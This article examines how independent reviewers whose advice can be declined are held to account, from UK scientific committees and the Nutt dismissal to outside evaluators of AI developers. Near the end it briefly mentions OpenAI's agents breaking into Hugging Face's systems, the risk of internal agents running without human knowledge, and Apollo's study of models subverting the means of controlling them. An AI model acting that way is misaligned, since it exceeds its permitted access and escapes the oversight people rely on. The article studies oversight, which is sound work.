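# Accountability of independent reviewers whose recommendations can be declined

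## Reviewers who advise and decision-makers who decide

Independent reviewers examine the work of a government department, company or other organisation from outside, then report what they found and what they think should change. They include scientific committees that advise ministers, ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints against public bodies), coroners, air accident investigators and, more recently, outside specialists who examine AI models for the companies that build them. Most of these reviewers can only recommend changes, which the minister or company receiving them is free to decline. The arrangement is common. According to the Cabinet Office's *Functional Review of Bodies Providing Expert Advice to Government* (2017), the United Kingdom had 463 public bodies in 2016, of which 141 were officially classed as advisory bodies, although 44 of these were local committees on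 justices of the peace, which inflates the count somewhat.

When a decision-maker declines a recommendation, it is not obvious what the reviewer should answer for, whether or not something later goes wrong. Some people want to know whether the reviewer did the work properly, others whether anybody followed the advice, and others whether outcomes improved. A reviewer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

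### The two-week case

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer is about to release a new model and asks an outside reviewer to examine its safety testing. The reviewer goes through the test records and reports that the developer tested the model only on short tasks, although customers will leave it working unattended for hours. The reviewer recommends two more weeks of testing on long tasks before release. The developer's executives read the report, decline the recommendation and release the model on the planned date.

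A reviewer is a person or body that examines a decision-maker's work from outside its chain of command and reports findings and recommendations. The decision-maker is the minister, agency or company that receives a recommendation and may decline it. A developer's own safety team might give the same advice, but it is not a reviewer in this sense because its members work for the executives who set the release date.

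Reviewers make findings about what is the case and recommendations about what someone should do about it. A decision-maker who declines a recommendation has not necessarily disputed any finding. For example, a reviewer might find that the developer ran no long tasks and recommend two more weeks of testing. The executives may fully accept that finding and still think two weeks is too long to spend. But if the reviewer overlooked a folder of long-task results, the recommendation loses its support, however prudent it sounded.

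### Reviews, audits, evaluations and vetoes

Writers on AI use "review", "audit" and "evaluation" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside checks on the companies that build the most capable AI systems, defines "evaluation" and "audit" more tightly but does not define "review". An evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. An audit is more formal. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards.

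A review differs from an evaluation or an audit mostly in its product, a report in which the reviewer advises a decision-maker on what to do. If the reviewer in the two-week case had only measured how often the model fails on long tasks, the work would have been an evaluation. Checking the developer's claim that it followed its published testing policy would have been an audit, or part of one. The work became a review when the reviewer advised the executives to wait. A single engagement can include all three, and Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to contain recommendations as well as conclusions.

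Advisory bodies also differ from bodies with a veto. If the reviewer had held a veto, the developer could not have released the model without the reviewer's consent, and the release would have been partly the reviewer's decision. The only reliable way to tell the two kinds of body apart is by what the recipient may lawfully do with their recommendations, because official labels are a poor guide. For example, the Cabinet Office lists the Sentencing Council for England and Wales among its advisory bodies, but courts must follow the council's sentencing guidelines unless the interests of justice require otherwise.

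The U.S. Code's provision on the *Establishment and purpose of advisory committees* limits federal advisory committees to advisory functions unless a statute or presidential directive specifically provides otherwise. Under the fuller text on Justia, only the President or an officer of the federal government decides the matters on which a committee reports.

### Why the advice does not bind

One reason to leave recommendations non-binding is that the reviewer has looked at only part of the problem. The UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010) ask scientific advisers to recognise that science is only part of the evidence ministers must consider. The government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) tells committees to bear in mind that policy rests on a range of factors besides their advice.

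In the two-week case, the reviewer examined the testing. The executives also have to consider contracts that promise a delivery date and the cost of a delay. They may also have to consider that customers will spend those two weeks using an older model with a security flaw that the new one fixes. The flaw bears directly on safety, and a reviewer whose remit covers only the new model would have no reason to know about it.

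The Food Standards Agency, the British food regulator, has tried to separate advice from decisions more exactly. According to the Cabinet Office, the agency's framework for working with its scientific committees distinguishes risk assessment from risk management, and committees are not to take on risk management decisions even if asked. A reviewer who writes "The model may fail on long tasks" is plainly assessing risk, while one who writes "Hold the release for two weeks" is close to managing it. This is some reason to expect decision-makers to contest recommendations more often than findings.

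The other main reason is authority. The 2010 principles refer to the government's "democratic mandate" to take decisions, and under the British system the minister, not the committee, answers to Parliament for what the department does. If the committee's advice were binding, the minister would have to defend decisions the committee had made.

This argument applies only partly to AI developers. Executives have legal authority to run their company, but that authority comes from its owners, and the people a faulty model would harm never gave them a mandate. The point about limited remits applies almost fully.

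The Cabinet Office also regards the separation between advice and decision-making as an expression of independence. The reasoning seems to be that a reviewer who made the decision would acquire a stake in the result, and would later be defending the decision rather than reporting on it. These reasons explain why reviewers usually only advise, but they do not rule out giving reviewers binding powers where the danger is great enough or the decision-maker's incentives are bad enough.

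### What accountability requires

People use "accountability" for almost anything they approve of in an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens likens the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposes a narrow definition. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is whoever is entitled to demand and judge the account, such as a parliament, a court, a board or, more loosely, the public.

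Transparency and consultation alone do not meet Bovens's definition of accountability. If the developer in the two-week case posts the reviewer's report on its website and takes no questions, it has been transparent, but no particular forum has examined its conduct. Asking users for their views before the release would be consultation, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct that somebody must now justify.

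Scholars have disagreed about the last element, and some hold that reporting, explaining and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, since that possibility distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. The forum need not actually impose any. He prefers the word "consequences", because "sanctions" would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries have no formal power to punish but are still very effective at securing redress. Consequences in his sense range from fines to bad publicity, and they include a veto where the forum has one. They may also come from someone other than the forum, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

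The monograph *An Interactionist View of Accountability* distinguishes answerability, the requirement to give reasons, from enforceability, the prospect that the forum's verdict will have consequences. The two need not go together. An actor may give a long, careful account to a parliamentary committee that never acts on it, while newspapers can end a politician's career despite having no formal power to sanction anyone. A reviewer who has to sit through a public hearing is answerable, but if their fee, appointment and reputation are safe whatever happens there, they face no sanction and so fall short of accountability on Bovens's definition.

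### Two accounts and their forums

Bovens treats ombudsmen and auditors as forums because they question and judge public bodies. The reviewer in the two-week case questions and judges the developer in a similar way. But the reviewer is also an actor that must explain its own conduct, so the case contains two separate accounts, one from the developer and one from the reviewer.

A developer that releases a model against a reviewer's advice has to explain why it declined that advice. The reviewer has to explain how it examined the testing and why it reported and recommended what it did. These responsibilities are easy to confuse. If the model later causes harm, somebody will ask why the reviewer did not prevent it, even though the developer made the decision to release. The confusion also helps the developer, which can say that it commissioned an independent review without explaining why it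 went ahead against the advice.

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* gives two main grounds on which a forum can claim an account from a political actor: the forum delegated power to the actor, or the actor's decisions affect the forum. Applied to a company's reviewers and decision-makers, delegation points to the developer's board and shareholders, while affectedness points to users and anybody else the model might harm. People who claim to have suffered from a decision must show that it left them worse off, and others may dispute the claim. A regulator or a court may also be a forum where a law gives it a role.

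The reviewer's forum is harder to identify. The same monograph leaves experts out of its scope because they have no official mandate to issue authoritative decisions and are not politically accountable. The UK government's code suggests a forum for scientific committees. A committee normally reports through its chair to the organisation that sponsors it, and the chair must keep a record of the committee's work so that the sponsor, which also receives the advice, can monitor and evaluate the committee's performance.

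Advisers whose recommendations can be declined are in an uncomfortable position and can face consequences. The British Ecological Society's *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*, a notice of the publication of the 2010 principles, records that they followed the dismissal of Professor David Nutt as chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. The final text of the principles affirms that advisers may communicate their advice publicly, within normal confidentiality limits, even when it appears inconsistent with government policy.

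The two-week case has the same structure, but the reviewer has less protection. The developer hired the reviewer, so by delegation it is the reviewer's forum, the body to which the reviewer must answer, and it can hire somebody else next time. Embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff, have an even closer relationship with the developer.

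A reviewer in this position needs to answer to some other forum for its account to matter much. That forum could be its professional peers. Bovens describes how professional bodies set codes of acceptable practice and enforce them through peer review, as medical tribunals do for doctors. Brundage and colleagues propose something comparable for AI, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The public could also serve as a forum, provided it can see the report.

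More forums do not necessarily improve accountability, however. Each forum wants different information and applies its own criteria, which Bovens calls "the problem of many eyes." The developer may judge the reviewer by whether the report arrived on time and kept trade secrets out, while a user injured by the model will want to know why the warning was not stronger.

### Process, uptake and outcome

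A forum also has to decide what it is judging. Bovens mentions, but does not develop, a distinction in the literature between accountability for process and accountability for product. "Product" is too broad for reviewers whose advice can be declined, because the effects of their recommendations depend on someone else's decision.

Process accountability means the forum judges how the reviewer reached and reported its conclusion. In the two-week case, the forum would ask whether the reviewer read all the records it had access to, whether it let the developer correct factual errors, and why it chose two weeks rather than one or six.

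Uptake is whether the decision-maker accepted a recommendation and carried it out, regardless of whether it did any good. In the two-week case there is no uptake. A decision-maker can also accept a recommendation without fully carrying it out. For example, the developer might have agreed to the two weeks and then stopped testing after four days.

The uptake of recommendations is weak evidence of how well a reviewer has performed. The Cabinet Office encourages advisory bodies to track what happens to their recommendations, but warns that the number or percentage accepted is not a direct measure of success. A department may put off a sound recommendation for budgetary reasons, even if the body that made it did its job well. A reviewer could also game the measure by finding out what the developer already planned to do and recommending that.

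Outcome accountability means the forum judges the reviewer by what happened afterwards. The same report makes the reviewer look prescient if the released model fails badly on a long task in its first month, but alarmist if the model runs for a year without trouble. Nobody knows what the extra tests would have found, because nobody ran them.

The developer, which chose the release date, is more responsible for the outcome than the reviewer, which argued against that date. Reviewers can still learn from outcomes. Bovens describes a learning perspective, in which accountability exists mainly to give officials feedback and a reason to improve. A reviewer could study a year of trouble-free operation to find out whether its worry about long tasks was exaggerated, without anyone treating the year as proof that the recommendation was wrong.

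## What reviewers in public bodies owe: consultation, openness and publication

A forum needs a standard for judging a reviewer's process, and British advisory bodies have a fairly detailed one. Alongside its 2017 functional review, the Cabinet Office issued a guide with 14 principles and 25 indicators of good practice. The UK government's code of practice for scientific committees, last updated in March 2024, gives more detail on how committees should write their advice and handle disagreements. Neither document is law, and a committee that cannot follow part of the code need only record why. However, English courts enforce their own rules when public bodies consult.

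### Mandate and interests

A reviewer first needs a clear remit. The Cabinet Office regards this as one of the most important signs of effectiveness and independence, partly because it lets a committee justify refusing work outside its competence. Remits are sometimes vague or missing. Among the periodic reviews of advisory bodies that the Cabinet Office examined, eight found no formal terms of reference and five found terms that did not match what the body was doing.

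A reviewer can start its own inquiries and still keep to its mandate. The terms of reference of the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council, which advises on benefits for people hurt at work, let it do this as well as answer requests from ministers, employers and the public. A reviewer that answers only its sponsor's questions could follow its mandate fully and still miss a problem because nobody asked about it.

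Members must also declare their interests. Under the UK government's code these include businesses, research funding, paid media work and the interests of close family. Members should consider whether the public would reasonably think an interest might influence them, and should withdraw from any discussion where they have a conflict. Nearly every expert will have something to declare, since most work in the field on which they advise. Readers who can find a declaration can allow for the interest, though declaring it does not remove it. When the Cabinet Office checked more than 70 websites in late 2016 and early 2017, around half of the bodies had no easily accessible, up-to-date register.

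### Consultation and the Gunning criteria

English law does not generally oblige public bodies to consult. *Specific proposals impacting rights needed to trigger consultation obligations* (Lewis, 2023), a barrister's note on the Court of Appeal's decision in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023), lists three situations in which a duty arises: a statute imposes one, people have a legitimate expectation of consultation because the body promised it or has consistently done it before, or a failure to consult would be conspicuously unfair. As the note's title suggests, there must also be a specific proposal that affects people's rights, so a committee gathering evidence at the start of a review probably has no duty to consult formally.

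Once a public authority does consult, even voluntarily, it has to meet a legal minimum. According to the Legal Action Group, a consultation that falls short is usually unlawful, and a court may quash the decision that follows from it. Lawyers call this minimum the Gunning criteria, after a 1985 case against Brent council. Monckton Chambers' *R Moseley v LB Haringey* (2014) traces them to Stephen Sedley, later a judge, who put them forward as counsel in that case. There are four:

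1. The consultation must take place while the proposals are still at a formative stage. This rules out asking for views once the decision has in effect been made.
2. The body must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposal intelligently and respond to it. This rules out a bare proposal that respondents can only like or dislike.
3. People must have adequate time to consider and respond. This rules out, for instance, issuing a long technical document on a Thursday and closing the consultation on Monday.
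4. The body must conscientiously take the responses into account before it settles the proposal. This rules out filing them unread, although the body may read them all and still disagree.

The requirement to give reasons can extend to rejected alternatives, as the UK Supreme Court's decision in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014) shows. Central government had cut councils' funding for council tax relief, and Haringey proposed to cover the gap by reducing relief for working-age claimants. Its consultation document did not mention that the council could instead raise council tax, cut services or use its reserves. Only about 20 of 1,287 responses referred to any other way of finding the money. The court unanimously declared the consultation unlawful because fairness required the council to mention the alternatives briefly and explain why it had rejected them.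 It did not order a new consultation because it considered that disproportionate by then.

These criteria suit decision-makers better than reviewers. A reviewer whose advice can be declined makes no final decision for a court to quash, at least not directly. Under the UK government's code, a committee consults to help it form a view on its advice, while consulting on policy options is generally the sponsor's job. A reviewer can still fail each of the four criteria. For example, a committee wastes everybody's time, as a council would, if it asks for comments on a draft report after agreeing its conclusions.

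### Letting criticised parties answer

People whom a report is going to criticise have a stronger claim to be heard than the general public. British inquiries commonly send them the relevant passages before publication and consider their replies, a practice called Maxwellisation. It is named after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who went to court in the early 1970s over government inspectors' reports on his business affairs. The courts accepted that inspectors must give a person a fair chance to answer criticism, but in 1974 the Court of Appeal refused to make them show Maxwell their tentative conclusions, so the practice goes further than the judgment required. For statutory inquiries, the Inquiry Rules 2006 now require the chair to send a warning letter before making any explicit or significant criticism of a person.

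Showing a draft to the party under review makes the review fairer and more accurate. In the two-week case, if the reviewer had overlooked a folder of long-task results, the developer would almost certainly have pointed it out after seeing a draft.

Maxwellisation can delay a report, as it did in Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into the Iraq war. The inquiry began in 2009, held its last public hearings in February 2011 and published its report in July 2016. Maxwellisation was under way by January 2015. That August, Chilcot was still waiting for the last replies, and families of soldiers who had died in Iraq were threatening to sue over the delay. Chilcot defended the process, saying it had led his team to government documents it had not been given before, some of which raised new issues. Maxwellisation accounts for only part of the seven years, since the inquiry also spent a long time negotiating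 over classified papers.

Delay matters more when a decision is pending. If the developer in the two-week case had a month to answer a draft, the model would be on sale before the reviewer could report. A few days to correct factual errors would probably provide most of the gain in accuracy. A longer right of reply makes more sense where a report could end somebody's career.

### Reasons and publication

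Under the UK government's code, a committee should give its advice in writing and in language the public can understand. It should explain its reasoning, state its assumptions and describe how uncertain it is. It should identify any outside information it relied on without reviewing. Where it offers several options, it should separate those that rest on different readings of the evidence from those that involve social or economic considerations, which lets a minister who rejects an option see whether the disagreement is about science.

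Committees should not hide disagreement for the sake of unanimity. If members cannot agree, the record should give the majority and minority positions with the reasons for each, although it need not name who held them. Once the committee has conveyed its position, members should support it and avoid undermining the committee's authority, which leaves dissenters little room to continue the argument outside the committee.

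Committees are expected to publish by default. The code's minimum is a programme of work, agendas, minutes, an annual report and final advice, though the chair and members may withhold the advice if they record why. Committees should normally release the advice when they give it to the sponsor, or as soon as practicable afterwards. A reviewer working for an AI developer has no such default, and what it can publish depends on its contract.

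Practice in 2016 fell well short of the guidance. The Cabinet Office found that just under half of advisory bodies did not publish minutes and that only around a third had published an annual report for the latest financial year. Some secrecy is reasonable. The Defence Nuclear Safety Committee, for example, publishes neither its minutes nor the names of its members. But many of the missing reports came from small committees with no obvious secrets, so neglect seems more likely.

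### Who controls the reviewer

The decision-maker largely sets the conditions under which a reviewer must meet these duties. Ministers appoint the members of advisory non-departmental public bodies, and officials may appoint the members of expert committees inside departments. The sponsoring organisation usually writes the terms of reference, decides whether to pay members and supplies the secretariat that prepares papers and minutes. Under the UK government's code, the sponsoring organisation also sets up the panels that recommend reappointments.

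According to the Cabinet Office, only four of the 141 advisory bodies had government funding above £1 million, and secretariats averaged three people, many of whom also did other work. No chair whom the Cabinet Office interviewed complained about resources, though chairs may have been reluctant to complain to a department that was reviewing public bodies. Eight pay review bodies have a more independent arrangement. They share the Office of Manpower Economics, a secretariat of about 30 civil servants who worked in a separate building from their parent department at the time of the review. One chair said that he could point to it as a sign of his body's independence.

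Formally, the government has little power to delay or edit a scientific committee's advice. Under the principles annexed to the UK government's code, the committee decides when to publish but should discuss the timing with the government beforehand. Ministers should not prejudge advice, or criticise or reject it before publication. There is an exception for overriding reasons such as national security. A department can influence the advice less visibly through the committee's secretariat, which drafts the papers and is usually staffed from the department that will receive the advice. Under the code, secretariat staff should act independently of departmental interests and give the chair a reason whenever they withhold information, but an outsider would probably struggle to check whether they do.

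Chilcot had less freedom because he needed the government's agreement to publish classified material. Negotiations over Tony Blair's messages to George W. Bush lasted until 2014.

### The dismissal of David Nutt

The most direct way to control a reviewer is to remove them. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs advises British ministers on the harms and legal classification of drugs, which runs from class A for the most harmful to class C. In 2009 its chair was David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist at the University of Bristol. The government had already moved cannabis from class C to class B against the council's advice and had declined to downgrade ecstasy. Corbyn (2009), in *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*, notes that the previous Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, had reprimanded Nutt for earlier remarks.

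In July 2009 Nutt gave a lecture at King's College London. Garside explains in *Open letter to the Home Secretary* that the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies had invited him and published an edited version on 29 October. Nutt argued that cannabis, ecstasy and LSD were less harmful than alcohol and tobacco. On 30 October the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, asked him to resign.

The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson* reports the reasons the minister gave the House of Commons. Johnson said that the chair's role was "to advise rather than criticise" government policy on drugs. He complained that Nutt had reopened decisions from February in the national media without telling the department, and had accused Johnson's predecessor of distorting scientific research. He also objected to an earlier article in which Nutt had compared the dangers of ecstasy and horse riding.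 But he called the council's work invaluable and said that the Home Office had accepted 20 of its 21 recommendations on cannabis. The rejected recommendation was on classification, the subject of the dispute.

Nutt replied that the government was the one out of line. *U.K. Drug Czar Fired for Saying Illegal Drugs Less Harmful Than Alcohol* quotes him saying that ministers were making scientific decisions "before they've even consulted with their experts." This resembles the complaint behind the first Gunning criterion, that the government had made up its mind before consulting.

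Johnson had a reasonable point that a minister needs a working relationship with his main adviser. Civitas' *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt's Resignation?* (2009) defended him and rejected the charge that he had suppressed Nutt's freedom of expression. But advising is difficult to separate from criticising, because an adviser cannot correct a minister's misdescription of the evidence without criticising the minister. If the chair must stay silent, the public has only the minister's version of the advice. On balance, Nutt seems to have had the stronger argument about explaining the science, and Johnson seems to have had a fairer complaint about the accusation against Smith, assuming it was unfounded.

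Two members of the council had resigned by the time Johnson spoke to the Commons. *CaSE responds to Quango State Consultation 2010* (Campaign for Science and Engineering, 2010) records that the campaign and Sense About Science, another charity, worked with leading scientists to draft principles for the treatment of independent advice. The Commons Science and Technology Committee wanted the finished principles included in the Ministerial Code, the rules of conduct for ministers (UK Parliament, *Report on independent scientific advice to government*, 2009). An altered version entered the code the following year. Harris, who criticised the government's draft in *Principled stand* (2009), thought it would make relations between ministers and advisers even worse. Harris was still unhappy with the final text two years later, when the government also revised its code for committees (Research Professional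 News, *Government updates guidance for science advisory committees*, 2011).

The rules might not have saved Nutt. The principles in the UK government's code protect advisers who speak publicly, but under them neither side should act to undermine mutual trust, and a minister in Johnson's position could say that the chair had done so. Under the code, members who speak in a personal capacity must not comment on the committee's outputs. A chair may explain the advice publicly, but if the chair disagrees with a decision, the code provides for private talks first, with policy officials and then with the department's chief scientific adviser. Complaints about breaches of the principles also go to chief scientific advisers, who work for the government.

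Later disagreements have been calmer. In 2013 the same council advised by an overwhelming majority against controlling khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant. The Cabinet Office records that the Home Secretary decided to control khat anyway and wrote to the council with her reasons.

### What a proper process can miss

Suppose a committee must advise on whether a food additive is safe. It keeps to that question, and its members declare their interests. It consults on an early draft, allows three months for replies and changes two passages as a result. The manufacturer sees the criticisms of its data and answers them. The committee then publishes its advice that the additive is safe, with full reasons and minutes. The advice is wrong, because the additive damages the liver after ten years and every study the committee used followed people for only two.

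This committee has met every duty described above, but it is still wrong. Consultation did not reveal the error because the respondents had read the same studies as the committee. Declaring interests would not have exposed it either, because nobody was biased. The members would probably not be liable for negligence. The UK government's code warns that negligent scientific advice can lead to civil liability, but negligence is broadly a failure to take reasonable care, and these members were careful.

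A check on process is better at finding other faults, such as an undeclared shareholding, a conclusion that predates the consultation or a minority view missing from the report. These are reasons to distrust a conclusion, but they don't show that it is false. The Supreme Court could declare Haringey's consultation unlawful without deciding whether cutting council tax relief was a bad way to fill the funding gap. Likewise, a biased committee might have called the additive dangerous for poor reasons and still been right.

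Some critics would change who sits on the committee. *Public Accountability of Advisory Committees*, the final paper of a symposium on public participation in risk management, concludes that existing procedures don't adequately ensure the integrity of committees' recommendations, and argues for including non-experts. A lay member might well have asked why nobody had studied people for longer than two years, the kind of question specialists stop asking, but could not have supplied the missing ten-year study.

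The duties to give reasons and publish help more here than the other duties, although their effect comes later. Under the UK government's code, a committee should record gaps in the data, publish enough detail for other experts to evaluate its judgement and, where appropriate, say what new information would lead it to reconsider. If the committee wrote that its evidence covered only two years of use, a doctor who saw liver damage in long-term users would know which part of the advice to challenge.

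## Who sets the terms of an AI safety review

Outside reviewers of AI developers have no equivalent of the UK government's code for scientific committees. A few laws now require audits, but as of December 2026, most of what these reviewers may examine, ask and publish still depends on their contracts with the developers.

Five terms of that contract largely determine what a review can find and report: the review's scope, the reviewer's access to records and systems, the reviewer's freedom to interview staff, the developer's power to redact the report, and the reviewer's right to publish it. In the two-week case, the developer could have used any of these terms to hide the gap in its testing. It could have asked the reviewer only whether the short tests were sound, withheld the test records, kept the reviewer away from the engineers, redacted the finding as confidential, or refused permission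 to publish.

A forum judging the reviewer's process has to look at the contract first, because it would be unfair to blame a reviewer for not examining records that the developer was entitled to withhold. But the reviewer chose to sign the contract, and a forum can fairly ask whether the reviewer told readers what it could not see.

In early reviews, METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says this work should not be called auditing. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to influence a release.

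By October 2025 METR had better terms, at least at Anthropic, where it was reviewing a risk report, a developer's own published argument about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic gave METR unredacted copies of the report and of an internal team's draft review of it, answered questions in writing, and let METR interview key employees.

### METR's pilot with four developers

In February 2026 METR began a larger exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined the risk that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) working inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers 16 February to 16 March.

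Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text of the model's reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR also wrote one public report on all four companies. It sent them a draft a week before planned publication, as a notice rather than a request for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

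The pilot examined companies rather than single models awaiting release. This seems a sensible change, because a review timed to product launches could miss a model that a company uses only internally. METR tentatively plans to repeat the pilot in late 2026.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. This was a real gain in editorial freedom for METR, which had to submit evaluation reports for approval under some earlier arrangements. However, the companies still controlled much of the evidence, so a company that could not delete METR's conclusion about it could still withhold the facts that would have persuaded a sceptical reader. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without notice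 to readers.

Until a company approved its non-public information for the report, it could also withdraw for any reason without METR telling the public. Readers of a report on four companies therefore can't know whether a fifth dropped out. This probably strengthened the companies' position in arguments over redactions, since METR knew that a company it annoyed could withdraw.

METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way. It offered silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for resisting redactions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good editing, and would bias the report only if flattering claims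 were held to a lower standard.

METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability." It also admits that it faced pressure, and these admissions work like a declaration of interests.

The same pressure affected a later investigation. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, examine its records. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also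 said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their drafting and redaction decisions.

### Anthropic's terms

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. He said the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day, and OpenAI later said that assessors should have "editorial independence."

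Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in private negotiations, at least at first. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Under one proposal, employees would have watched the evaluators at work. Another would have stopped evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

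The companies had some reason to worry about leaks. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds secrets from several competing developers is an obvious target.

Anthropic's talks had become more open by 8 October, according to one of Reuters' sources, and a week later the company announced its terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company's solution is to show evaluators the confidential material and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

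Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, according to a Reuters report on CNA. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge publicly. Those in the third also get employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

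METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have desks and company hardware at Anthropic, with roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share it, after internal approval, if there is a strong enough reason. Withholding the architecture could matter for safety, since a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning people can read.

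Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed in advance. This protects METR from a developer that might call a passage confidential because it is embarrassing. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing text. Readers will then know about the dispute but won't be able to settle it themselves.

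These terms don't apply to everyone. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. It told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. New evaluators may well make more mistakes, but Anthropic could correct those with a right to comment, whereas a right to approve also lets it block an accurate report.

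Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, whom regulators station inside large banks because the banks know their own risks better than outsiders do. It concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is probably that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later, on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with four organisations, each with a different task.

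Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the means of controlling it or its successors. Apollo will ask whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

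METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two agreeing on its scope.

Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks on site examining the tests OpenAI uses to check models for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab will report to both the company and the public. However, Zvi Mowshowitz, who analysed the agreements on his Substack, thezvi, notes that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan a further eight weeks or so of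 work in early 2027, which would include examining how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has the role least like a reviewer's, and its work looks more like technical consulting. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for the work, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns.

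METR's contract with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI differ most on access and interviews.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Four questions about subversion by models |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams, with three main exclusions | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
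| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR may publicly question | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | No company veto over findings | Two reports, with restrictions on what employees have said |

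Apollo's terms have strengths. They let it publish its methods and conclusions, list the questions it could not assess, and explain how redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to check them. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them an essential part of the pilot. They would have helped in METR's earlier exercise, where some supporting details were removed without comment.

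### What employees can tell reviewers

Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if it can establish the information independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team dropped a test after a new model did badly on it. Apollo can look for the old results and report the episode if it finds them. If it doesn't find them, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined, but it cannot repeat what the engineer said.

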